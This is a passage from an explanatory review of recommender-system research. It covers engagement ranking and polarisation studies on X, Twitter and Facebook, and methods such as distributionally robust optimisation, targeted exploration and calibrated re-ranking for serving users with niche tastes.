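|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm was more likely to promote | −0.23 | −0.04 |
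| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values. Across all users, the correlation in the second row was −0.15. It would have been positive if the algorithm had reinforced these choices by promoting the posts that best fit each user's values. The algorithm promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

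Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People like and repost things that match their values, but they also reply to posts to argue with them. In the code X published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2% chance of getting a reply counts for as much as one with a 54% chance of getting a like. The system then treats an angry reply as a sign of interest and shows the user more similar posts.

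In the study, the algorithm did not surround people with posts that matched their values, which undermines one criticism of engagement ranking. Its choices also did not reflect what people said they cared about, which supports another criticism. A click or reply shows that a user reacted to a post, but not necessarily that they wanted to see it.

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes only how the algorithm chose among posts from accounts that people already followed. Those posts already tended to match users' values, so the whole feed may still have matched them more often than not. The result for Republicans is also unstable, because their correlation was slightly positive (0.04) in a replication. For Democrats it was −0.20, close to the original figure.

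There is less evidence about replies. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded from 149 people, only 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. The researchers say that the explanation still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, overstates the findings when it says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up the rest of the recorded engagement, and both matched people's values.

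X has since changed its ranking, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as confirming that the system once favoured replies and that angry replies led to more posts of the same kind. Bier wrote that giving extra weight to replies to friends' posts had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study describes a version of the feed that no longer exists, though his account supports the researchers' explanation of how it worked.

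### What people say they want to see

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, without knowing which feed it came from.

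Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed contained more anger and hostility towards the other side, and its political tweets left people feeling worse about their opponents. Users were reacting to single tweets, so these results don't show lasting changes in attitudes.

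Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about the same amount towards the other side. A feed based on people's stated preferences could therefore be closer to an echo chamber than one based on their clicks.

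The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. With a larger pool, the system might have found civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing agreement.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), X users set how much weight their feeds should give to different values. The resulting order was uncorrelated with X's engagement ranking, which again suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people would choose. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on users' values could become "value echo chambers", but speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views.

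### Why researchers disagree about the null results

Critics of the Facebook and Instagram experiments plausibly argue that three months is too short to undo years of exposure. But length alone can't explain why those experiments found no effect, since Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week and Gauthier and colleagues found one after seven weeks. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their 23-minute sessions. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in one journal and found that many had changed people's opinions, even though the median exposure was 101 seconds.

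The null results are also closer to the positive ones than they appear. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and switching on X's algorithm moved political views by 0.12 standard deviations. If warmth towards the other party has a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 2.1-degree change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is about 0.11 standard deviations. An effect of that size on Facebook could have gone undetected.

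Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning off ranking on Facebook and Instagram did not change people's views because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, so a chronological feed kept showing them posts from the same accounts. This explanation fits the experiment by Guess and colleagues better than the one by Nyhan and colleagues, in which Facebook demoted like-minded sources even when users followed them. In that experiment, people's views may have been too settled to change in three months, or like-minded posts may have had little effect on them.

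Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for the idea that old follows matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes the followed accounts along with the ranking, but it also removes everything else on Facebook and frees up time, so the trial can't isolate the effect of follows.

A different objection is that ranking changes what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people learn from this which kinds spread, gradually changing what is available to everyone. Milli and colleagues raise the same possibility.

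Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds can't detect this effect, because people in the control group also see posts that authors wrote with the algorithm in mind. Suppose 10% of posts would be hostile without ranking, and authors who learn what spreads raise this to 15%. A ranked feed then selects hostile posts slightly more often, so its users see 17%. A trial that compares ranked and chronological feeds would find a difference of 2 percentage points, although ranking raised the share by 7.

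Clementson's commentary is an argument about how to interpret existing results and does not measure the size of the effect. It shows that a null result for individual users is compatible with harm to everyone, but not that such harm has occurred. Testing for this harm would require giving whole communities different rankings and tracking what their members post, which would be hard for outside researchers without a platform's help.

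The evidence so far makes it unlikely that recommendations rapidly radicalise most users. But ranking can have a political effect, as switching on X's algorithm did. The effects of many years of exposure remain unknown.

### Polarisation is not the same as poor service to a minority

Results about polarisation, whether positive or null, provide little evidence about crowding-out. A feed could leave everyone's politics unchanged and still never show Eve a silent film, or it could harden people's views while giving them all what they want.

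None of these studies breaks down its results by how unusual users' tastes are. Ge and colleagues compare people who follow recommendations with people who don't. Liu and colleagues report results for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital skills or earlier exposure to like-minded content. Piccardi and colleagues found none across the characteristics they had chosen in advance, including party. Milli and colleagues break down their results by demographic group.

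The closest parallel to crowding-out, where a group is served less well because other people's reactions determine what it sees, is the position of Democrats in Epstein and colleagues' study. The posts that got the most engagement across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, and the algorithm's choices suited Democrats less well. But it is not clear that Democrats were a minority in the sense of supplying little of X's data. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected a year earlier, liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones.

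Milli and colleagues' method could directly measure whether a platform serves users with niche tastes poorly. Researchers would identify these users from their earlier behaviour, then ask them and mainstream users whether they want to see each post in their ranked and chronological feeds. If niche users wanted fewer of the ranked posts than the chronological ones while mainstream users wanted more, the ranking would be making the feed better for the majority but worse for the minority.

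## Changing the training objective and the data collected

If a model serves some users badly, its developers can give those users more weight in training, or train the model to improve results for whichever users it serves worst. They can also collect better data by showing people items the model has little data on. All three methods change the model's scores, whereas re-ranking only reorders items the model has already scored.

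### Counting some users' errors more heavily

Cost-sensitive training multiplies each user's loss by a weight before adding it to the total. In a service with 900 majority users and 100 minority users, the majority's losses normally count for nine times as much in total. Giving each minority user a weight of 9 would make the two groups count equally.

Li tested a form of cost-sensitive training that needs no group labels, using four datasets. Li first trained an ordinary model, measured each user's NDCG on hidden items and ranked the users by that score. Li then retrained the model, giving each user a weight that fell smoothly from the worst-served user to the best-served. The table shows how NDCG changed when the worst-served user had 50 times the weight of the best-served.

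| Users, by NDCG under the ordinary model | Films | Beer | Digital music | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served fifth | +3.6% | +2.0% | +4.8% | +3.9% |
| Second fifth | +3.3% | −3.1% | +3.7% | +2.5% |
| Middle fifth | +0.7% | −3.9% | +1.9% | +0.9% |
| Fourth fifth | −0.2% | −2.9% | −0.1% | −0.8% |
| Best-served fifth | −0.8% | −2.3% | −4.9% | −2.7% |
| All users | +0.9% | −2.4% | +0.1% | +0.1% |

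On three of the datasets, the worst-served users gained accuracy and the overall average barely changed. On the beer data, four of the five groups lost accuracy. Li thinks well-served users would probably not notice their losses, but expressing the losses as percentages makes them look smaller than they are. On digital music, the best-served fifth lost 0.026 in NDCG, more than twice the 0.011 that the worst-served fifth gained.

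Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Li sorted users into fifths by their test scores under the ordinary model. Some users will have landed in the bottom fifth because that model happened to perform badly for them, and they would tend to do better under any retrained model. When Li instead grouped users by how similar their histories were to other people's, the least mainstream fifth gained 2.9% on films but only about 0.2% on the two Amazon datasets (digital music and musical instruments). Li's explanation is that similarity is a poor guide to who gets bad recommendations. Retraining the ordinary model from a different random start and measuring the same fifths would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

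Li also tried giving the highest weights to users with unusual histories, regardless of how accurate their recommendations were. This lowered overall accuracy on all four datasets. On the film and beer datasets, accuracy fell for all five groups of users, including the worst-served fifth. Weighting users by the accuracy of their recommendations therefore seems better than weighting them by how unusual their tastes are.

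Measuring accuracy for individual users takes enough data on each one, though. Li recommends at least four interactions per user in each of the training, validation and test sets, and required five. This excluded users with fewer than 15 interactions, who may be the most at risk of disengaging.

### Active users with niche tastes

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, give most weight to people who use a service heavily and prefer unpopular items. They count users as niche if the items in their history are less popular than the median user's, and as active if they have more interactions than the median. In three datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews, active niche users made up about a quarter of users but supplied 38% to 45% of interactions.

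To find out whose data was most useful, the researchers trained a model on a fifth of the users, added users of one type, and measured how much accuracy improved for the original fifth. Adding active niche users improved overall accuracy the most on all three datasets. This is plausible because someone who has watched 300 obscure films gives the model a lot of information about which obscure films appeal to the same people.

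Their method, PAIR, multiplies a user's weight by the number of interactions raised to a power α, and divides an item's weight by its popularity raised to a power β. The table shows an invented example with α and β both set to 0.5, which means taking square roots.

| User | Films watched | Viewers per film | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, niche | 400 | 25 | 20/5 = 4 | 73% |
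| Light, niche | 25 | 25 | 5/5 = 1 | 18% |
| Active, mainstream | 400 | 2,500 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 7% |
| Light, mainstream | 25 | 2,500 | 5/50 = 0.1 | 2% |

Equal weighting would give each of these users 25%, so the method reduces the light niche user's influence even though it is meant to help people with niche tastes.

The effect on niche users' recommendations depended heavily on the model. This table gives recall over the top 20 items for niche users.

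| Dataset | Matrix factorisation | With PAIR | LightGCN | With PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 0.1201 | 0.1401 | 0.2006 | 0.2005 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.0273 | 0.0347 | 0.0628 | 0.0655 |
| Amazon (books) | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.0315 | 0.0316 |

PAIR raised overall recall by 20.1% on average for matrix factorisation and by 1.2% for LightGCN, a graph-based model. But LightGCN without PAIR served niche users far better than matrix factorisation with it. A team using matrix factorisation would probably help these users more by switching to LightGCN than by adding PAIR.

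The weight on active users also contributes less to the gain than the averages suggest. For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, the best setting for α was zero, so activity contributed nothing. On Yelp, weighting by item popularity alone did slightly better than PAIR (0.0356). Weighting by activity did help LightGCN on Yelp, where popularity weighting alone reached only 0.0640.

Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for light niche users, and their definition counts half of all users as niche. A team worried about a small group that is clicking less would have to do its own measurements for that group.

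### Training for the worst-served users

In distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, developers don't fix the weights in advance. They train the model against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. The version by Hashimoto and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest share of users to protect, such as 10%.
2. Use that share to limit how far the weights can move from 1. The distance is the average of (weight − 1)² over the data.
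3. Among all the reweightings within the limit, find the one that gives the current model the highest average loss.
4. Adjust the model to reduce that loss, and repeat.

Putting all the weight on a tenth of the data gives those examples a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of zero. The distance is then 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9, so a limit of 9 is enough to cover any group of that size. Hashimoto and colleagues use a looser limit, (1/0.1 − 1)² = 81, which allows all the weight to fall on as little as 1.2% of the data. The looser limit protects smaller groups but also gives a few odd accounts more influence.

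Searching through reweightings can be slow for a large model. An equivalent method uses a loss threshold. Examples with a loss below the threshold contribute nothing to the training objective, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, a user with a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and a user with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.4² = 0.16, or 16 times as much. If improving the model for the worst-served users pushes another user's loss above the threshold, that user starts to count again.

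The procedure needs no group labels because it uses only the losses. For any group that makes up at least the chosen share, the method's reweightings include one that puts all the weight on that group. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the group's average loss, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers the upper bound on the group's average.

Take the earlier example in which every user gets the same output and loss is squared distance, but with 900 users who want −1 and 100 who want +1. With a DRO threshold of 0.9, the results are:

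| | Ordinary training | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| Majority's loss | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Minority's loss | 3.24 | 1.08 |
| Average loss | 0.36 | 0.94 |

DRO cuts the minority's loss by two thirds, but the majority's loss becomes 23 times as large. A model that can tell the groups apart could help the minority while raising the majority's loss much less.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulated classification task, where one group's accuracy collapsed under ordinary training, DRO kept it at about 80%.

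### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people, using systems that suggest the next word as someone types. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets in Standard American English and African-American English, which they treated as the minority dialect. They used five different mixes of the dialects and trained on each mix with and without DRO, producing ten systems.

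Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with help from one system. Fifty people tried each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 survey responses. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

The researchers used the answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention would change as the mix of users changed. In the resulting simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share willing to continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

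Nobody actually left a service in this experiment. The researchers assigned the tweets, so many participants may not have spoken the dialect they were typing, and people doing a short paid task have little reason to care about a system's future. Comments also suggested that participants valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not measure. The result is encouraging for DRO, but it is weak evidence about recommendation, where logs don't record whether someone would have liked an item they never saw.

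### What DRO has achieved in recommender systems

Wen, Yi and colleagues brought distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to recommendation in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, after finding in a simulation that ordinary training widened the gap between user groups. Much of the later work minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a chosen share of users who are served worst. When that share is 30%, minimising CVaR is a form of DRO in which no user can count for more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times their normal weight.

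In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) developed a fast version for matrix factorisation and compared it with iALS, the widely used method from the studies of children's recommendations. The table shows recall over the top 20 items for the smaller film dataset and the top 50 for the others.

| Dataset | iALS, all users | CVaR method, all users | iALS, worst 30% | CVaR method, worst 30% |
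|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.3450 | 0.3517 | 0.1166 | 0.1279 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.5263 | 0.5308 | 0.2085 | 0.2152 |
| Million Song Dataset | 0.3590 | 0.3585 | 0.0963 | 0.0983 |

Scores for the worst-served 30% of users rose modestly, by between 2% and 10%, and the overall average barely changed. Each pass over the data took less than 10% longer than with iALS. But the worst-served 30% are the users who scored lowest under each model, so they may be different people in the two columns, and the table doesn't show that any particular group gained.

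A simpler CVaR method did worse than iALS on all three datasets, even for the worst-served users. It ignores every user below a threshold, and this abrupt cutoff makes the training problem harder to solve. The method still had not converged after 50 passes, whereas Togashi and colleagues' version, which smooths the threshold, converged after about ten. A team that sees no benefit from DRO should check whether training has converged before rejecting it.

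*Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2024) compared CVaR with two kinds of DRO that use group labels. The recommender, SASRec, predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. The label-based methods performed poorly when users belonged to several groups. Overlapping groups are not a problem for CVaR because it picks out the examples with the highest losses in each batch of training data. It gave the best results for the groups and also improved overall accuracy.

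Some recent work uses DRO for purposes other than helping the worst-served users. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) compares its method with DRO for protecting groups of items. Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, use DRO to choose a more diverse list for each user. A claim that a recommender is "distributionally robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the developers reweighted.

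### Noisy data and the wrong minority

DRO gives the most weight to high losses, and a loss can be high because the data is bad. Suppose a service has 900 mainstream users with a loss of 0.3, 60 minority users with a loss of 0.8, and 40 bots that click at random and have a loss of 1.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the mainstream users don't affect the next training update. Each remaining account affects it in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the threshold, so the minority's total influence is 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the bots' is 40 × 0.8 = 32. The bots therefore have 84% of the influence, although no model can learn to predict random clicks.

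Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that an attacker could create accounts that look just like those of a badly served minority. Later work suggests the problem matters in practice. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) finds, using theory and experiments, that existing DRO recommenders are vulnerable to noisy data and adds a step to remove the noise.

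Softmax loss, a common objective for training recommenders, has the same weakness. *Correct and Weight* (2026) explains that minimising it is a form of DRO, so it amplifies the influence of noisy examples. The noise includes items that users would like but have never seen, which training treats as unwanted. If a model correctly gives the silent film a high score for Eve, the blank in the log makes that score look like a large error, so training pushes it down especially hard.

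Even with clean data, DRO may protect users other than those the developers had in mind, such as people with erratic habits or households that share an account. The guarantee for a group is also loose when losses vary widely within groups. A well-served majority can contain a few people with very high losses, and DRO will concentrate on them. For these reasons, Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups that need protection are already known.

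A team can check for both problems by looking at which users have the highest weights at the end of training. Inspecting a sample of these accounts should reveal many of the bots. If some users have volunteered which group they belong to, the team can also see whether the intended group got more weight. Finally, the team can measure accuracy on held-out data. If accuracy for the heavily weighted users improves only on the training data, the model is probably memorising noise.

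### Why exploration alone can still starve a minority's items

To learn about tastes missing from the log, the system needs to explore, which means showing users items whose appeal is uncertain and recording how they respond. But a system that explores to maximise total clicks can still stop recommending items that suit minority users.

*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of visitors like only item A and one third like only item B. The system shows each visitor one item and has no information about them. Its best policy is always to show A, which disappoints a third of visitors. More data doesn't help, because the system's estimate that A is more popular is already correct.

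UCB, the exploration method that always tries unseen items first, ends up with the same policy. It adds a bonus to each item's average score, and the bonus shrinks as the system shows the item more. With the formula that Ling and Ziani use, B would reach only about 130 of the first 10,000 visitors and about 240 of the first million, and only a third of the visitors it reached would like it.

In their model, the system uses no information about the current visitor, not even past clicks. Most recommenders use past clicks, so the result applies most directly to new and logged-out visitors. It also applies to some extent when a model can't distinguish minority users from everyone else.

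### What targeted exploration needs, and who pays for it

A system that can identify a visitor's group can keep separate statistics for each group and learn that B is the minority's favourite. Ling and Ziani prove that learning separately for every combination of groups eventually works for all of them. But eight overlapping groups can form up to 256 combinations, and some will have very few members. In the hardest cases, recommendations for a group that makes up 1% of visitors take 100 times as long to reach a given average quality as they would if every visitor belonged to it.

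Groups can learn faster by sharing data, provided that membership predicts taste. Ling and Ziani simulated 200,000 visits to a catalogue of 15 books and another of 15 board games. Sharing generally worked better than learning separately on the book data, but they had constructed each reader's tastes as an average of their book clubs' tastes. For the board games, they estimated tastes separately for each combination of groups, and learning separately usually worked as well as sharing or better.

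The system should also record the probability of showing each item it explores. If it shows an item to only one in 50 eligible users and gets ten clicks, it would have received about 500 had it shown the item to all of them. A model that doesn't account for this will treat the item as unpopular.

Exploration makes recommendations worse in the short term because most of the items it tries will be unsuitable. Showing each of 1,000 items 50 times to members of a group takes 50,000 showings. In a group of 100,000 people, that is one showing for every two people, but in a group of 1,000 it is an average of 50 per person. Users in the smaller group, who already get the worst recommendations, would therefore get many more bad ones.

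Showing the items to majority users would spread the burden, but it would reveal little about what the minority likes. It would be better to narrow the candidates by using item descriptions or asking people about their tastes. With 40 plausible items instead of 1,000, each person in the group of 1,000 would need only two showings.

### How much novelty people will accept

People may also differ in how much exploration they tolerate. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define a user's saturation point as the level at which more exploration no longer improves their recommendations. They ran four recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening histories from Last.fm. For each user, they sorted the recommendation lists by variety and checked how often the user's next real choice was among the recommended items.

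After the first few levels of exploration, more variety often brought no further improvement and sometimes made the lists less accurate. This saturation point varied widely between users. On MovieLens, it tended to come earlier for users with short histories. On Last.fm, many users of one neural model reached it almost immediately. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that using one level of exploration for everyone can disadvantage some users.

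That conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers did not vary exploration deliberately, and the users had made their choices without seeing these lists. The results therefore show how well the varied lists predict past behaviour, not how people react to novelty.

The measure may also make saturation look earlier than it is. A user counts as saturated at the first level where accuracy does not rise. If the model never correctly predicts a user's next choice, that user's accuracy is zero at every level, so they count as saturated from the start. Scores based on a short history are also noisier, so they are more likely to dip early by chance.

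A direct test would randomly vary the share of unfamiliar items in users' lists and measure whether those users come back. If users with short histories turn out to be less tolerant of unfamiliar items, developers will face a difficult choice, because these are the users they most need data about. Until someone runs such a test, a reasonable precaution is to limit the number of unfamiliar items each user sees and show fewer to those who repeatedly skip them.

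### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the team knows about the group, how large the group is and how reliable the log is. With CVaR, the protected share should be no larger than the group. Training for the worst 30% does not guarantee better recommendations for a group that makes up 5% of users, because the average for the worst 30% can improve while that group's recommendations get worse. But with a very small share, training depends on few users, so noise affects it more. In a service with 10,000 users, protecting the worst 1% means training on about 100 people at a time.

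| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels and plenty of data on the group | Give the group's losses more weight | A model with too little capacity serves the majority much worse |
| Missing or overlapping labels, but a fairly clean log | CVaR | The worst-served users aren't the intended group |
| Missing labels and a noisy log | Remove suspicious accounts, then use moderate weights based on each user's accuracy | The clean-up removes real people with unusual tastes |
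| A very small group, or members with short histories | Ask about tastes and use item descriptions | People don't answer, or the descriptions miss what they care about |
| A group that has rarely seen suitable items | Targeted exploration with a limit for each user | Group members see too many unsuitable items |

Some groups need both exploration and extra weight. If exploration adds 200 clicks on silent films to a log of a million, they make up only 0.02% of the data and may have little effect on a model trained in the ordinary way.

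## Re-ranking for diversity and fairness, and what it costs

Re-ranking reorders the items a model has already scored, so it works with any model and needs no retraining. But it can't help Eve if the model didn't retrieve the silent film. Most methods give up some measured accuracy to get a more varied list, a closer match to the user's range of interests, or more exposure for little-known creators. Whether users would notice the loss depends on how they use the list.

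### Why accuracy alone gives one-sided lists

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) considers a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Suppose this user wants romance on 70% of evenings and action on the other 30%, and the system has no other information. A list of ten romances has 10 × 0.7 = 7 expected matches, while a list of seven romances and three action films has 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8. A system that maximises accuracy will therefore recommend no action films.

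Knowing which films are most popular may not change this. Steck, a Netflix researcher, estimated from MovieLens data that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so the tenth romance still ranks above the best action film. A user with a 65/35 split would get at least one action film in the top ten, because 0.65/0.35 is 1.86, which is less than 2.1.

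This crowding-out happens within one person's interests and can affect people with mainstream tastes. On a shared account, it can remove everything the less active person likes. Steck looked at the tenth of MovieLens users whose recommendations matched their histories worst. Documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched but were almost absent from their top 50 recommendations.

### Steck's objective and the greedy procedure

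Calibration means matching the mix of categories in a user's recommendations to the mix in that user's history. Steck chooses the list that maximises:

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × distance from the user's own mix

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the list leaves out a genre the user watches. The weight λ runs from 0 (accuracy only) to 1 (calibration only).

Checking every possible list would take too long, so Steck builds one greedily, starting with an empty list and repeatedly adding the film that gives the highest value of the objective. Suppose the 70/30 user's best romances score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the best action film scores 0.5. The top romance is picked first. With λ at 0.5, adding a second romance would bring the objective to 0.28 and adding the action film would bring it to 0.66, so the action film goes second. With λ at 0.2, the values are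 1.13 for the second romance and 1.10 for the action film, so the romance goes second and the action film third.

The greedy list always reaches at least 63% of the maximum value of a closely related objective. *ExCalibR* (2023) reports much better trade-offs from exact optimisation.

Steck tested the procedure on MovieLens, measuring recall and distance at different values of λ.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Distance, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Distance, top 50 |
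|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

At λ = 0.5, the distance in the top ten falls by 60% and recall by only 5%. At λ = 0.99, Steck's default, recall falls by more than half in the top ten but by only 10% in the top 50. Steck therefore suggests raising λ gradually down the list, so that the first few items stay almost the same and later ones cover the user's lesser interests.

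### When the conflict disappears

Expected matches count every film on the list, but most people watch one film in an evening. If any film of the right genre will do, the all-romance list gives this user a suitable film on 70% of evenings, and the seven-to-three mix does so every evening. The mix is better for the user even though it has 5.8 expected matches and the all-romance list has 7.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues generalise this result in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023). In their model, a user wants one type of item at a time. If the user uses only the best few items on the list, and that number stays fixed as the list gets longer, the best list usually contains a mix of types. If the user uses everything on the list and items of the same type are equally promising, the best list contains only the type the user is most likely to want.

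The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose that the system can't predict which films this user will love, and that film quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The first romance adds 0.7 to the expected value of the best suitable film, the second adds 0.7/2, and the third adds 0.7/3. Action films add 0.3, 0.3/2 and 0.3/3. The seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, while an eighth romance would add only 0.0875. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, which is the mix that Steck recommends. Its expected value is 2.36, compared with 2.05 for ten romances.

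But a calibrated list isn't always best. Under different assumptions about quality, Peng and colleagues' formulas give these shares for the 70/30 user when the list is long.

| How much users enjoy films of the genre they want | Romance | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Each film either satisfies them or doesn't, with the same chance for all | 50% | 50% |
| Enjoyment is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum | 60% | 40% |
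| Exponential distribution | 70% | 30% |
| A few films are far better than the rest (Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 84% | 16% |

A list should give more space to types that are hard to get right. Suppose a romance satisfies the user half the time they want romance, but an action film satisfies them only a fifth of the time they want action. The best list of ten has five of each and satisfies the user on 88% of evenings, compared with 84% for the calibrated list and 70% for ten romances. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give ice cream more space than milk because people are fussier about ice cream. A recommender usually has the least data on niche tastes, so its niche suggestions fail more often, and by this argument it should offer more of them.

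The model assumes that the user looks through the whole list and wants only one type at a time. This fits a film menu better than a music stream, where the listener hears nearly every track. The mixed list would still score lower on a standard offline accuracy test, so some of the accuracy loss reported for diversity comes from the metric and isn't a loss to users.

### Diversity, calibration, equal service and fair exposure

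Re-ranking can aim for variety within each list, calibration to each user, equally good service for different groups of users, or fair exposure for creators. A system can meet one of these goals and fail another, though people often treat them as the same goal.

| What the system does | Goal met | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shows ten romances to someone who has watched only romances | Calibration | Variety |
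| Shows the 70/30 user one film from each of ten genres | Variety | Calibration |
| Gives every user the right genre mix, but picks films within each genre that only mainstream users like | Calibration | Equal service |
| Always shows the same one of two equally good romances | Equal service | Fair exposure |
| Gives unpopular films equal exposure by showing them mostly to niche users | Fair exposure | Equal service |

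Wang and Joachims (2020), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, prove that diversity, fairness to users and fairness to items are independent goals, and that pursuing only one can harm the others. They define user fairness with a function that gives more credit for improvements to badly served groups. If the function is a logarithm, raising a group's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising an equally large group's from 0.4 to 0.8. They define item fairness as exposure in proportion to merit, measured by average relevance. Their ranking method pursues all three goals together.

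### Calibrating to a history that the system has shaped

Calibration treats a user's history as a record of their tastes, although the system influenced what they watched. Suppose Eve would choose opera half the time, but the service has mostly shown her other things, so opera makes up only 20% of her history. A calibrated list of ten contains two opera films. If Eve watches roughly in proportion to what she sees, her history stays at 20% opera, and every later list also includes too little of it.

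Steck recognises that calibrated lists can keep users in a filter bubble, and proposes blending the user's history with either equal shares for all genres or the average of all users' histories. This helps with genres the user has never watched. With ten genres and a 20% weight on equal shares, a genre that Eve has never tried rises from 0% to 2% of the target. But opera falls from 20% to 18%, further from the half that Eve wants. If opera makes up 1% of the average history, blending that in instead would reduce opera to 16%.

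Tastes also change. Lin (2024) describes a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers before moving on to historical novels and then science fiction. A list based on all ten years of reading would look well calibrated but seem out of date to the reader. Giving recent choices more weight fixes this, but those choices may also be the ones the current system influenced most. Asking users about their tastes, or using their responses to randomly chosen items, would give a target that depends less on past recommendations.

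The same problem can also affect the people being recommended. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey with the same main title as Steck's paper, warn that calibration on job sites could preserve existing bias. If a recruiter has mostly contacted men, a list calibrated to that history will mostly contain men.

### Keeping niche creators on the platform

Minority users also depend on creators making what they like. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and 210 users, split into groups of 100, 100 and 10. Each user sees one creator's work. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group.

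| | Popular creator | Niche creator | Unpopular creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If everyone sees their favourite, all three groups get 0.9. But the niche creator then gets only 10 of 210 showings, or 4.8%, and creators in this model usually leave if they get less than 10%. Once the niche creator has gone, the third group, which is the minority, can get at most 0.2, even though the recommendations were perfectly accurate.

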